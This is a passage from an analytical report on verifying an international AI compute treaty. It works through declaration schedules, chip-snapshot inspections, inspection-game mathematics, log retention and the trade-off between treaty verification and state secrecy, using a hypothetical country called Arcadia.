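A government that plans to cheat will start just after a cut-off date, so the percentages between 0 and 100 overstate the schedule's chance of exposing its run. The 49 percent for quarterly reports falls to zero against such a government. A random start date is a better assumption for a company that breaks the limit without its government's knowledge, or for a treaty that keeps its cut-off dates secret until they have passed.

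Both formulas assume that the checks always expose a false declaration, which is a very strong assumption given how immature most of the checking methods are. Suppose each false declaration has a 30 percent chance of being caught. The fortnightly schedule produces only one fully analysed declaration during a 29-day run, so the chance of exposure in time is 30 percent. During a 90-day run it produces five, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.7^5, or 83 percent. Even that figure is probably too high, because it treats the five checks as independent. If Arcadia can forge its logs well enough to pass the first check, the same forgery will probably pass the next four.

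None of the schedules can catch a three-day run. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a remedy that does not depend on reporting schedules, which is to use chips that cannot run certain computations without a licence. Both the check and the enforcement would then happen before the computation. This would take years to introduce, since chips with such features would have to replace the existing ones gradually.

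The same work divides the timing of verification into four moments:

1. The state applies the treaty's rules.
2. The state gives the verifier a commitment about what it did.
3. The verifier is able to check the claim.
4. The partners enforce the treaty, if they have to.

The gap between the second and third moments is easy to overlook. A state could lock its records against changes every day, in a form nobody else can read, and let the verifier open them six months later. The reporting lag would appear to be one day, but detection would take more than six months. In the formula above, the lag ends only when the verifier can use the information.

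Harack and colleagues see the same conflict between a verifier's need for speed and a state's need to protect its secrets, but they add that both sides might want a tight timetable because rapid iteration can make cooperation more robust, a familiar idea in game theory. If Arcadia's partners can respond to a violation within three weeks, they risk at most three weeks of one-sided restraint, which also limits Arcadia's gain from cheating to three weeks' advantage.

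### Why a fixed interval goes out of date

If the chips available to a violator doubled every seven months, as those at the largest site have, the 29-day run would take about 14 days after seven months and 7 days after fourteen. Better algorithms would also shorten it. At Epoch AI's central estimate of threefold progress a year, a developer needs a third of the FLOP to get the same result one year later. Together, the two trends cut training time by almost a factor of ten each year, so a model that takes 29 days to train today would take about three days a year from now. The fortnightly schedule, with its 21-day worst case, would become too slow in less than two months.

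This is the most alarming version of the calculation, and it probably overstates the speed. The world's largest data centre is a poor guide to the number of chips a state can hide. Growth in computing power may also slow. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the time needed to build it. The treaty might also freeze chip holdings. Better algorithms alone would then shorten the 29 days to about ten within a year, and the fortnightly schedule would fail after three and a half months instead of two.

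More chips let a violator reach the 10^26 FLOP ceiling sooner, whereas better algorithms let a developer train the same model legally, in a run that stays under the ceiling. The obvious response is to lower the ceiling, but a stricter treaty needs faster declarations to catch the smallest runs it forbids, because a run just above 10^25 FLOP takes a tenth as long as one just above 10^26.

Negotiators could write the formula into the treaty instead of a fixed number of days, and recalculate the interval whenever the ceiling or the holdings change. They would have to agree on how many chips a state could divert without being noticed. If Arcadia could divert all 100,000, the shortest forbidden run would take three days, and no practical schedule would catch it. If checks left only 10 percent of the chips unaccounted for, the run would take 29 days. At 1 percent, it would take 289 days, and a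 quarterly declaration would be enough. Better checks would therefore allow a longer interval between declarations, and a state worried about its secrets may accept the checks for that reason.

### How many chips could arrive between two counts

Usage declarations have to be frequent enough that a training run can't start and finish between them. For declarations of chip holdings, the danger is that a country could acquire enough new chips after one count to complete a forbidden run before the next.

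Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's stock of computing power has grown by about 2.2 times a year. If Arcadia's holdings grew at that rate, about 22,000 H100-equivalents would arrive in a quarter and about 3,000 in a fortnight. If they arrived steadily and began running at once, the new chips could perform about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP by the end of the quarter, more than three times Arcadia's ceiling. By the end of a fortnight, they could perform about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the ceiling. A longer interval brings more chips and gives each of them more time to run, so the total rises with roughly the square of the interval.

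Real deliveries come in batches, like the 5,000 H100-equivalents that Arcadia receives on 10 February. Those chips could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 58 days, by 9 April, three weeks before the quarterly declaration is due on 30 April. The event notice is due by 17 February, when the run would have 51 days left even if it started the day the chips arrived. A prompt event notice can therefore be the main check on holdings, with a quarterly count to catch mistakes and omissions.

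A violator would not send an event notice, so the treaty body would need a matching report from the seller, much as the IAEA compares reports from both ends of a uranium shipment. Chip shipments are so large that diverting a small fraction could supply a covert run. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips designed by Google, at roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100-equivalents. If 1 percent of those shipments were diverted, the resulting 20,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in two weeks.

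A count of the world's AI chips goes out of date quickly. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported the world total in January 2026. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. A treaty body that relied on last year's total would miss a large share of existing chips.

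Trade between Malaysia and China shows how long a discrepancy can last when nobody has a duty to compare the records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI published the comparison in September 2026 and said the gap was consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. This is not proof, because trade statistics can disagree for innocent reasons. But if the gap consisted of AI chips, it would amount to about 100,000 H100-equivalents at an assumed $30,000 each, enough for the 29-day run.

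### What a late discovery is still worth

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought his contemporaries worried too much about detection. In *After Detection – What?* (1961), he asked what a country could do once it had caught another in a violation. He had already argued in a RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), that the risk of detection deters a government only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains.

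Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, reviews the responses to a detected violation that Iklé considered. Iklé expected economic and political sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. He had little faith in world opinion, because people forget. He divided military responses into restorative measures, which recreate the situation that would have existed without the treaty, and punitive measures, which leave the violator worse off than that. Restorative measures deter poorly, since the violator loses nothing by trying.

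A small model shows how lateness changes the calculation. Let G be what the violator gains from a finished run, q the chance that its partners discover the run at some point, and P the penalty. If discovery always comes early enough to stop the run, the violator keeps its gain only when it escapes notice. Cheating does not pay when

q × P > (1 − q) × G.

If discovery always comes after the run has ended, the violator keeps its gain either way, and cheating does not pay when

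q × P > G.

With a 90 percent chance of discovery, the penalty P must exceed one ninth of the gain in the early case and ten ninths of the gain in the late case, a tenfold difference. Late discovery can still deter, but only if the partners are willing to take drastic action. If they use purely restorative measures, P is zero and neither condition can hold.

The violator keeps its gain because a training run produces weights, the adjusted numbers that make up the finished model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on an ordinary disk. Inspectors can in principle seize diverted plutonium if they find it, but if they find forbidden weights, they can delete only the copies they know about, and Arcadia cannot prove that no others exist. This is the best argument for accepting the burden of fast declarations.

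But weights can't be used without chips to run them, so a treaty can still limit deployment. Scher and Thiergart suggest strong security to keep weights from leaving a data centre, along with close monitoring of what happens inside. That would suit a permitted model better than a covert one, whose owner wants copies elsewhere. A verifier with a good account of Arcadia's chips could still prevent Arcadia from serving the forbidden model to millions of users or running thousands of copies as automated researchers. The verifier could do much less about a few servers in a basement, which may be enough for someone who wants help with a cyberattack or a pathogen. How useful it is to discover a run late therefore depends on which danger the treaty is meant to prevent.

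Testing the deployed model may also expose the violation. Harack and colleagues point out that tests at a later stage can check whether a developer followed the rules at an earlier one. Their example is a model with an ability it could only have learned from forbidden data. A model that performs far better than its declared training could explain would also raise suspicion.

A late discovery also limits how much further a violator can go. Under the quarterly schedule, Arcadia could complete four 29-day runs before day 136, each building on the last. Discovery on that day could prevent the fifth. It would also release Arcadia's partners from their own restraint, so Arcadia's lead would stop growing. Without any declaration, the partners might keep holding back for years after Arcadia had stopped.

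The partners still have to agree that a violation took place. Iklé wanted evidence that the public would accept as authoritative and impartial, and Roberts describes how hard this was to achieve. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but it failed to convince many friendly governments and damaged their trust in later American claims. Roberts adds that states may not join a response to cheating that does not threaten them directly. A verifier that announced a violation after four days of analysis, based on a 10 percent gap in the chip-hours, could meet the same disbelief. Waiting for a second declaration to confirm the gap would strengthen its case, but the 29-day run would finish before then.

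## Checking chips and logs between declarations

Under a quarterly schedule, Arcadia could finish its 29-day run more than three months before a declaration exposed it. The treaty body could respond by demanding declarations more often. It could also leave the schedule alone and check the chips between declarations, much as the IAEA's interim visits fall between yearly inventories. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes how such checks could work for AI chips and calculates how many a verifier would need. (Chinchilla is a language model that serves as one of the paper's examples.)

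### Random snapshots on randomly chosen chips

A large model's weights do not fit into one chip's memory, so each chip in a training run holds and updates a slice of them. Under Shavit's proposal, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would copy that slice, as a "weight snapshot", to storage at random moments. A snapshot can identify a training run because a different sequence of data and settings is very unlikely to produce the same weights. The timing must be random because an operator who knew when the next snapshot was due could load harmless weights just before it.

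The state stores the snapshot, and the chip keeps only a short value that fixes its content, so nobody can swap the snapshot later. Developers also have to keep a training transcript for each run, with the data in the order used, the settings, and copies of the whole model from several stages. When an inspector finds a snapshot, the developer must produce the matching transcript. The two sides then test whether the transcript is genuine by repeating a few segments of the run on a small cluster that both trust. A genuine transcript shows how much computing the run used and whether it broke the rules.

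Inspectors would draw chips at random from an international register of chip owners. Arcadia would have to present exactly those chips, in the data centre or at a neutral site. The inspectors would compare serial numbers, read the logs and look for tampering. Shavit wants physical inspections because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its built-in protections and make it send false reports. Most such attacks damage the chip, and an inspector would probably notice.

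A large training run occupies thousands of chips, and a single incriminating snapshot exposes it, so a small sample can be enough.

### How many chips inspectors would have to examine

Shavit's Equation 1 gives the number:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − (H ÷ (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × T_m)))] × (T_m ÷ T)

- s is the number of chips that inspectors examine in each monitoring period.
- p is the probability of detection that the verifier wants.
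- H is the size of run, in FLOP, above which the treaty's rules apply.
- a is the number of FLOP that one chip can perform in a day.
- T is the number of days that the violator takes to perform H FLOP.
- C is the number of chips the state owns.
- f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day.
- T_m is the length of a monitoring period in days. The verifier wants to discover the run at most this long after it ends.

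The run needs at least H ÷ (a × T) chips, so a randomly drawn chip took part with probability H ÷ (a × T × C). A chip that worked on the run for one monitoring period holds at least one snapshot with probability 1 − e^(−f × T_m). The product of these probabilities is x, the chance that one sampled chip exposes the run. Over the whole run, inspectors examine s × T ÷ T_m chips, and the chance that none of them exposes the run is (1 − x)^(s × T ÷ T_m). Setting this chance equal to 1 − p and solving for s gives the equation.

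A snapshot proves a violation only if the chip took it after the run passed H, and a run that stops just above H leaves almost no such snapshots. Shavit therefore promises detection only for runs that reach 2H. T covers only the second half of such a run.

The equation also assumes that the violator runs every chip at top speed, which favors the violator by keeping the number of chips involved as small as possible. T has to be a whole number of monitoring periods, or discovery may come one period later. The riskier assumptions are that the register lists every chip the state owns, and that each chip has either an accurate log or visible signs of tampering. If a government could make several companies lend a few chips each, C would have to include all of those companies' chips.

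One of Shavit's examples is a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, the projected requirement for a Chinchilla-style model with a trillion weights. Suppose the state owns 100,000 H100s, each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average (f = 0.1), T is 30 days, and the verifier wants a 90 percent chance of detection. An H100 performs at most 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so the run needs

1.27 × 10^26 ÷ (8.64 × 10^19 × 30) ≈ 49,000 chips,

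or 49 percent of the state's stock. With a 30-day monitoring period, 95 percent of those chips hold a snapshot, so x = 0.49 × 0.95 = 0.466, and

s = log 0.1 ÷ log(1 − 0.466) ≈ 3.7 chips per period, or about 45 a year.

With a 7-day period, only 50 percent of the chips hold a snapshot, so x = 0.247, and

s = [log 0.1 ÷ log(1 − 0.247)] × (7 ÷ 30) ≈ 1.9 chips per period, or about 99 a year.

Inspectors can only examine whole chips, so in practice they would look at four a month or two a week.

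Shavit's table gives 60 samples a year for the 30-day case instead of 45. The equation yields 60 if log(1 − x) is replaced with −x, a common approximation that is accurate only when x is small. The extra samples help if a violator trains on fewer chips for longer, which makes each sampled chip less likely to be one of them. Shavit finds that training this way lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 percent, because a longer run goes through more rounds of sampling. That result covers runs that use up to a fifth of the state's chips. The run in this example uses almost half, and the same calculation shows the chance falling from 90 to about 82 percent if the run takes ten times as long. With 60 samples a year, the chance would stay at 90 percent or above however long the run took.

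Weekly checks require twice as many samples only because snapshots are rare. If each chip took a snapshot every day instead of every ten days, about 42 samples a year would be enough for either monitoring period. But each snapshot briefly freezes a chip, and the other chips in the run may have to wait for it, so honest developers would lose computing time to the extra snapshots.

The weekly checks also give earlier warning than a single inspection at the end of the 30 days. If inspectors examine two chips a week, the chance that they have found the run is 43 percent one week into the second half of the run, 68 percent after two weeks and 82 percent after three.

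Smaller runs are harder to find. Arcadia's treaty has a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, which the 80-day covert run barely exceeds. Inspectors could catch this run only if the treaty required a declaration for every run above 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so that snapshots from the second 40 days would be incriminating. The run would need only about 1,450 of Arcadia's 100,000 chips if they ran at top speed. With a 20-day monitoring period and the same values for f and p, inspectors would have to examine about 92 chips per period, or roughly 1,670 a year, which is still less than 2 percent of Arcadia's chips.

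Shavit also estimates the effort for the whole world. If there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would need to take about 232,000 samples a year to catch a run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere within 30 days of its end. At 1,000 chips a year each, that would require 232 inspectors; the IAEA had 280 in 2021. The estimate is not out of date yet, because it assumes the equivalent of 30 million H100s, about twice the world total in January 2026. It does not include the people who would check the transcripts.

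### What engineers still have to build

The weakest part of the proposal is the test of whether a transcript is genuine. It builds on proof-of-learning, a method for developers to show that they trained a model, and researchers had already published attacks that defeat the original version. A treaty violator would be a tougher opponent than that method was designed for, because it knows the true transcript and may be willing to use more computing power on a forgery than on the run itself. Shavit leaves a secure test to future research.

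Chips used for work other than training, such as climate modelling, leave another gap. Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell such work from training, so a state would have to be allowed to exempt some of its chips, and the verifier's assurance would cover only the rest. Many chips on the market in 2023 also lacked the necessary security features.

In July 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges for checks inside the chip. Some of the security features these checks would need are already common in AI chips. But engineers still need a reliable way to confirm which program a chip is running, and a way to check that a finished chip matches its published design. Chipmakers would then have to adopt the new features.

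Since 2023, researchers have proposed more detailed ways to check from outside the chip. Baker and colleagues suggest, for example, that power meters could show whether the declared work accounts for all of a data centre's computing. Operators could fit some of these devices to existing chips, which would avoid waiting for a new generation. But the power-meter approach still depends on a test for forged transcripts, and somebody has to build the trusted clusters.

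The figure of 45 samples a year applies to a system that nobody has built. Until somebody does, inspectors would have to check usage mostly from the operator's own logs, which are easier to forge.

### Why the dates should be hard to predict

Inspectors also have to decide when to visit, and Cochran's complaint about fixed nuclear inspection dates applies to chips as well. Mathematicians study the choice of dates as an inspection game, in which the inspector wants to discover a violation as early as possible and the opponent wants to delay the discovery. A 1982 paper by H. Diamond solved an important version. According to *Imperfect Inspection Games*, the model grew out of the maintenance problem of when to check a machine that may have failed unnoticed. Diamond replaced the machine with an opponent who chooses when to break the rules.

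*Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) sets out the solution for a single interim inspection. In the model, the reference period has length 1, and a thorough check at its end always finds a violation. The interim inspection takes place at time t, and the violation starts at time s. If the violation starts before the interim inspection, the detection time is t − s. Otherwise it goes undetected until the final check, and the detection time is 1 − s.

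If the inspector always comes at the midpoint, a violation can last at most 0.5. The violator reaches that maximum by starting either at time 0 or just after the inspection.

Now suppose the inspector picks the date at random between 0 and some last date t*, with probability density q(t). The expected detection time for a violation that starts at s is

D(s) = ∫₀ˢ (1 − s) q(t) dt + ∫ₛ^(t*) (t − s) q(t) dt.

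The first integral covers inspections that come too early, and the second covers those that find the violation. The inspector wants D(s) to be the same for every s up to t*, so that the violator gains nothing by choosing its moment. The derivative of D(s) must therefore be zero:

(1 − s) q(s) − 1 = 0, so q(s) = 1 ÷ (1 − s).

The probabilities have to add up to 1, and this determines the last date:

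∫₀^(t*) dt ÷ (1 − t) = −ln(1 − t*) = 1, so t* = 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63.

A violation that starts at t* comes too late for the interim inspection and lasts until the final check, so its detection time is 1 − t* = 1/e, or about 0.37. The expected detection time is the same for any earlier start and shorter for any later one. The inspector cannot improve on this, because the violator can also randomise its start so that the expected time is at least 1/e whatever date the inspector picks.

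In a 90-day interval, a violation can go undetected for 45 days if the inspector always visits on day 45. The best random schedule places the visit between day 0 and day 57 and lowers the expected detection time to 33 days. To pick the day, the inspector draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and visits on day 90 × (1 − e^(−u)). For example, a draw of 0.5 means a visit on day 35.

The 33 days are an average, so a violation can last longer. A violation that starts on day 0 has a 31 percent chance of lasting longer than the 45 days that the fixed visit would have allowed. If it starts on day 30, there is a 41 percent chance that the inspectors have already visited, in which case it lasts 60 days.

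More visits shorten both figures:

| Interim inspections in 90 days | Evenly spaced, known dates: longest detection time | Best random dates: expected detection time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 days | 33 days |
| 2 | 30 days | 19 days |
| 3 | 22.5 days | 13.5 days |

An inspector making several visits should use one random number to set all the dates, as in Diamond's solution, because dates drawn separately can bunch together. For two visits in 90 days, a draw of 0.5 puts the visits on days 20 and 58.

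These results assume that an inspection always finds a violation in progress. If an inspection misses a violation with probability β, the expected detection time with one random visit rises from 1/e to e^(−(1 − β)) of the period. An inspector who misses one violation in ten takes 37 days on average to detect a violation, instead of 33, and one who misses half takes 55.

*Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2010) applied the model to a European nuclear storage site with a conversion time of three months. One random visit a year gave an expected detection time of 4.4 months, and two cut it to 2.6 months, below the conversion time. If the IAEA could visit only by joining the European Union's own inspectors on two of their three scheduled interim visits, the expected detection time rose to four months. The study still did not recommend letting the IAEA choose its dates completely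 freely, because separate visits would place an extra burden on the plant's operator. A compute treaty would face the same choice if national regulators also inspected data centres.

### When the state can see the inspectors

Random inspection dates help only if the violator cannot wait for the inspection to pass before starting. Suppose Arcadia knows that one visit will come in the 90 days, and let m be the average date of that visit. If Arcadia starts on day 0, detection takes m days on average. If it waits until the inspectors have left, detection takes 90 − m days on average. The two averages add up to 90, so at least one of them is 45 days or more, however the inspectors choose the date. Avenhaus and Krieger show that a fixed inspection at the midpoint is optimal in this case, even if the inspector announces it.

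Arcadia would certainly notice inspectors who asked for chips by serial number. Remote checks would be harder to notice. A violator who noticed one of Shavit's snapshots would still have no safe period afterward, because each chip takes them at a constant average rate, so a snapshot today does not make one tomorrow any less likely.

Average detection time may also be the wrong target for a compute treaty. Diamond's model assumes that a violator gains steadily each day it goes undetected, which fits some violations reasonably well. But a training run is worth most once it is complete, so a verifier cares more about whether an inspection comes before the run ends. In their study of storage sites, Avenhaus and Krieger call this a "critical time" problem, as opposed to "playing for time".

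The best schedule for one can be useless for the other. Diamond's random visit never comes after day 57, which leaves 33 days before the final check. Arcadia could start its 29-day run on day 57 and finish on day 86 with no risk of inspection. If the inspector instead chose day 29, 58 or 87 with equal probability, the visit would have a one in three chance of falling during any 29-day run in the period, provided that Arcadia could not tell whether it had already happened.

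If the inspected party can see when a visit happens, inspectors should come with the same small probability every day, regardless of when they last came. With an average of one visit every 90 days, the formula for random nuclear inspections gives a 28 percent chance of a visit during a 29-day run. The chance rises to 62 percent with an average of one visit every 30 days, and to 94 percent with one every ten days.

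With this method, some quarters will have no visit. If visits average one every 90 days, a violation that starts on day 0 lasts 57 days on average, longer than with a visit fixed at the midpoint. The method is probably still worthwhile for a treaty whose main purpose is to stop runs before they finish.

Inspections can also deter a state from starting to cheat. In *Playing for time* (2005), Avenhaus and Canty add the cost of false alarms to the model and find equilibria in which the inspected side obeys the rules. Without false alarms, a state will obey if the penalty exceeds its daily gain from cheating multiplied by the expected detection time. In the 90-day example, a hidden random visit deters cheating if the penalty is worth more than 33 days of gains. For a fixed visit, the penalty must be worth more than 45 days. This is only a rough guide for a finished training run, because its value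 does not grow steadily by the day.

### How long logs have to survive

An inspector can check a declaration only against records that still exist. Suppose Arcadia's treaty requires operators to keep logs for 90 days and declarations are quarterly. A 29-day run that starts on 1 January ends on 29 January. The operator may delete the run's last log entry on 29 April, one day before the declaration arrives on 30 April. Arcadia could then leave out the run without forging any logs.

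The minimum retention period for logs has to exceed the reporting interval and the reporting lag combined. For the quarterly schedule, logs should last 136 days, which is the worst-case detection time including the verifier's analysis. If the verifier wants to wait for a second declaration before accusing anyone, it needs the original logs for another 91 days, for a total of 227.

Training transcripts have to be kept even longer. A snapshot from the end of a run can be interpreted only with the record of how the run began. Without that record, Arcadia could pass off one long run as several short ones, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from random weights that the verifier can reproduce. The transcript then has to be kept from the first day of training until the check, which is more than 15 months for an 11-month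 run under the quarterly schedule.

With a fixed retention period, a state could also file its declaration late and let the evidence expire first. Shavit's proposal avoids this because developers keep transcripts until the verifier has inspected them. A treaty could combine the two rules by setting a minimum retention period and forbidding deletion until the verifier has closed its review of the declaration.

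Storing snapshots would be a modest expense. With one snapshot per chip every ten days, Arcadia's 100,000 chips would produce 10,000 a day, or about 1.4 million in 136 days. At 40 gigabytes each, they would take up 54 petabytes. The disks would cost about $1.1 million at an assumed $20 per terabyte, compared with $3 billion for the chips at $30,000 each. Transcripts would add to the storage needed, since a single copy of a large model can take up terabytes. Arcadia's companies would probably worry more about theft, because the archive would contain their models and training data, and keeping it longer would give thieves more time to reach it.

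## What a reporting delay protects

The case for a long reporting lag is that rivals learn about the work of Arcadia's law-abiding companies too late to use it. This holds only if the information loses its value to rivals before the delay leaves the verifier too little time to respond to a violation.

### What a rival could learn from a weekly total

Take the large permitted run that an Arcadian company starts on 15 March 2030, and suppose it uses 40,000 chips. If Arcadia declared its usage every week, the training total would jump from about 2.6 million chip-hours to 9.3 million in the week from 15 March. A week has 168 hours, so a rival could work out the size of the run:

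(9.3 − 2.6) million chip-hours ÷ 168 hours ≈ 40,000 chips.

The rival would also know which week the run began. If the inference total fell in the same week, the rival would know that Arcadia can quickly move thousands of chips from serving customers to training, which would help it estimate how fast Arcadia could mobilise its computing in a crisis. A later dip would suggest an outage. When the total fell back to 2.6 million, the run would probably be over and a new model on its way.

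Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, worries about such inferences in *Proving the Negative*, an article for the security website War on the Rocks. He writes that a monitor checking whether a run stayed below a threshold could also learn where a state's computing has bottlenecks, which facilities support national-security work, and how a laboratory organises its training. Even a series of summary figures may show the timing of a laboratory's experiments. A rival could combine these figures with satellite images, power consumption, hiring and publications to estimate when the next model is due.

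Some of these facts go out of date much faster than others. The lifetimes in this table are rough judgements:

| Fact | Why a rival would want it | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|
| An outage | Arcadia is temporarily weaker | Days or weeks, until the repair |
| The start of a large run | Helps to predict the next model | Usually some months, until the model's release |
| The rhythm of experiments | Helps to predict the next run | As long as the laboratory keeps its habits |
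| The speed of mobilisation | Shows what Arcadia could do in a crisis | Probably years |
| The location of sites | Targets for spying, sabotage or attack | As long as the buildings stand |
| Total capacity | Shows how far ahead or behind Arcadia is | Years, because a rival can correct for growth |

The last row holds even though chip holdings grow quickly, because a rival that knows the growth rate can correct an old total. If Arcadia's holdings grow 2.2-fold a year, a total that is six months old is about a third too low, and the rival can multiply it by √2.2, or about 1.5, to get a fair estimate of the current one.

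A lag could therefore protect the dates of outages and runs, but it would do almost nothing to protect sites. Arcadia's treaty also requires the company to announce its run 30 days before it starts, so a lag on the usage declaration protects the start date only if the treaty body does not pass that notice on to Arcadia's rivals.

### Why the same access reassures and exposes

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this kind of exposure is the main obstacle to arms control. The two political scientists model a state that could arm in secret and another that monitors it. Let τ be the chance that the monitoring state detects an attempt to arm in a given period. A deal deters secret cheating only if

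δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k.

- λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds within the period.
- S is the surplus that the deal creates, which is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance.
- G is what the violator gains by succeeding, compared with being caught and punished.
- k is the cost of the attempt.
- δ is a discount for benefits that come later.

The left side is the reward the violator can expect to lose. The violator loses it if the attempt fails and the monitoring state detects it, or if the attempt succeeds, because in the model everyone sees a new weapon at once. The right side is what the violator can expect to gain. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the faster and more reliably a state can arm, the better the monitoring has to be.

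A covert training run is a harder case than the one in the model, because a finished AI model can stay secret. The violator may then keep the reward as well as the gain, so τ would have to be even higher.

Inspections and reports may reveal a state's weaknesses as well as its compliance. If they reveal enough, the monitoring state does better by exploiting those weaknesses, through an attack or its own arms build-up, than by keeping the deal. In the model, openness therefore has to be high enough to deter cheating but low enough to be safe for the state that opens up. If the minimum is above the maximum, no deal is possible. If monitoring revealed only compliance, some acceptable level of openness would always exist, however tempting it was to cheat.

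Britain resisted arms inspections between the world wars because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen. The Admiralty thought the shortage acceptable only while other countries did not know about it, and the First Lord of the Admiralty called it the "bareness of the cupboard". Iraq obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War, even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, because it feared that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. High-level American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. A state that demands a long reporting lag is therefore not necessarily planning to cheat, although its rivals may well assume that it is.

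The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 protected missile designs by limiting what inspectors could learn. At a Soviet missile plant, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. A delay would have been a poor substitute because a missile's design stays sensitive for years.

Vaynman extended the argument to new technology in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021). Her term "demonstrable control" means that a state can limit what a monitoring tool collects, including when and how often, and that these limits can be proved. The conflict disappears for anything a rival can already observe without help. As satellites improve, a state that could once see only a military base may notice that vehicles tend to arrive there every Monday. So Arcadia gains nothing by delaying a report of something its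 rivals can see by satellite.

Daley applies both works to an imagined agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. He expects the problems to make each other worse. A state afraid of what its rival might infer will supply less data, which leaves the rival less certain about compliance. The rival's domestic critics then use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis software may not help, because it makes secrets easier to infer as well as cheating easier to detect.

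He also limits the argument to cases where both sides value early warning. If a lead in AI could become permanent, the leader would have little reason to accept monitoring on any timetable.

### Whether holdings are less sensitive than usage

Baker and colleagues consider declarations of ownership less sensitive than declarations of use. In their scheme, a usage declaration includes model weights, training data and code, although special hardware would keep the verifier from copying them. A competitor that stole the weights would have the model, but it could not use a list of data centres so directly. They concede that an enemy could use the list to pick military targets, but point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. They add that deterrence and physical shielding could reduce the risk.

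This ranking depends on what a usage declaration contains. Arcadia declares only total chip-hours, and nobody can build a model from those. The sensitive information is mostly timing, which becomes less sensitive over time. A holdings declaration may contain sites and capacity, which stay useful for years, so it could be the more damaging of the two under a treaty that asks only for usage totals.

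The nuclear precedent is also weaker than it looks. Coe and Vaynman note that satellites could already monitor missiles in fixed silos, so a superpower revealed little by declaring them. Satellites can also monitor large commercial data centres, but declaring the address of a military cluster in an unmarked building would give a rival new information.

A state may also want to hide how few chips it has. If Arcadia has fewer than its rivals believe, one honest holdings figure ends that useful misconception, whether it arrives after ten days or six months. Baker and colleagues' ranking seems right for detailed records of use and for states whose sites and capacity are already widely known, but it could be wrong elsewhere. Either way, a deliberate lag does little to protect information about holdings, so a treaty might as well require it promptly and protect it by restricting who sees the addresses.

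### A model of how the value fades

A simple way to compare lags is to assume that information loses half its value in each fixed period, like a radioactive substance:

value left = 2^(−lag ÷ half-life).

The half-life is a guess, because no known study has measured how fast information about a rival's chip use loses its value. Any estimate has to rely on related data, such as how long a language model stays at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Since February 2024 the lead has changed 17 times and the median model has kept it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. News that a rival is training a model probably matters less once other models have overtaken it, so seven weeks is a plausible scale for the half-life. It is only a plausible scale because the index measures model capabilities, not the value of espionage.

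Other estimates of how long information stays sensitive are easy to defend. GPT-4 led other models for about a year. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, and a government trying to close that gap might value information for about as long. Information about an outage may matter for only a week.

| Reporting lag | Half-life of 1 week | Half-life of 7 weeks | Half-life of 7 months |
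|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 74% | 96% | 99% |
| 10 days | 37% | 87% | 97% |
| 30 days | 5% | 65% | 91% |
| 13 weeks | under 1% | 28% | 74% |
| 26 weeks | under 1% | 8% | 55% |

To expose the 29-day covert run before it ends, a fortnightly schedule with four days of analysis can have a lag of at most ten days. The run is then exposed on day 28 (14 + 10 + 4), one day before it ends, which leaves no time for a response. With a seven-week half-life, the information still has 87 percent of its value after a ten-day lag. A 26-week lag would leave only 8 percent, but it is six times as long as the run. Even halving the value would take a lag of 49 days.

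On these assumptions, a lag short enough to expose a month-long run protects little. This result does not depend much on the shape of the curve. If the value fell in a straight line to zero over 14 weeks, 90 percent would remain after ten days. The shorter the half-life, the more a lag protects, so a ten-day lag may still be worth having for outages.

The conflict is much milder when covert runs have to be slow. If strict checks left Arcadia only 1,000 chips to divert unnoticed, a run just above its ceiling would take 289 days. With quarterly declarations and 15 days of analysis, the longest lag that still exposes the run before it ends is

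289 − 91 − 15 = 183 days,

or about 26 weeks. Arcadia could keep its recent usage private for half a year, and about 92 percent of the information's value would have gone by the time its rivals saw it.

### Averages hide dates, and archives bring them back

A longer averaging period hides timing even without a lag. By 31 March, the run that started on 15 March has used about 16 million of the 50 million chip-hours that Arcadia declares for permitted training in the quarter. About 7,600 chips running for all 90 days would have used the same amount. A rival that receives only the quarterly total cannot tell which of these happened, even if it receives the total on 1 April.

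News of an event early in the quarter also loses value before the cut-off date. With a 30-day lag and a seven-week half-life, news of an event on the cut-off date keeps 65 percent of its value when it is reported, but the average for events across the quarter is about 37 percent.

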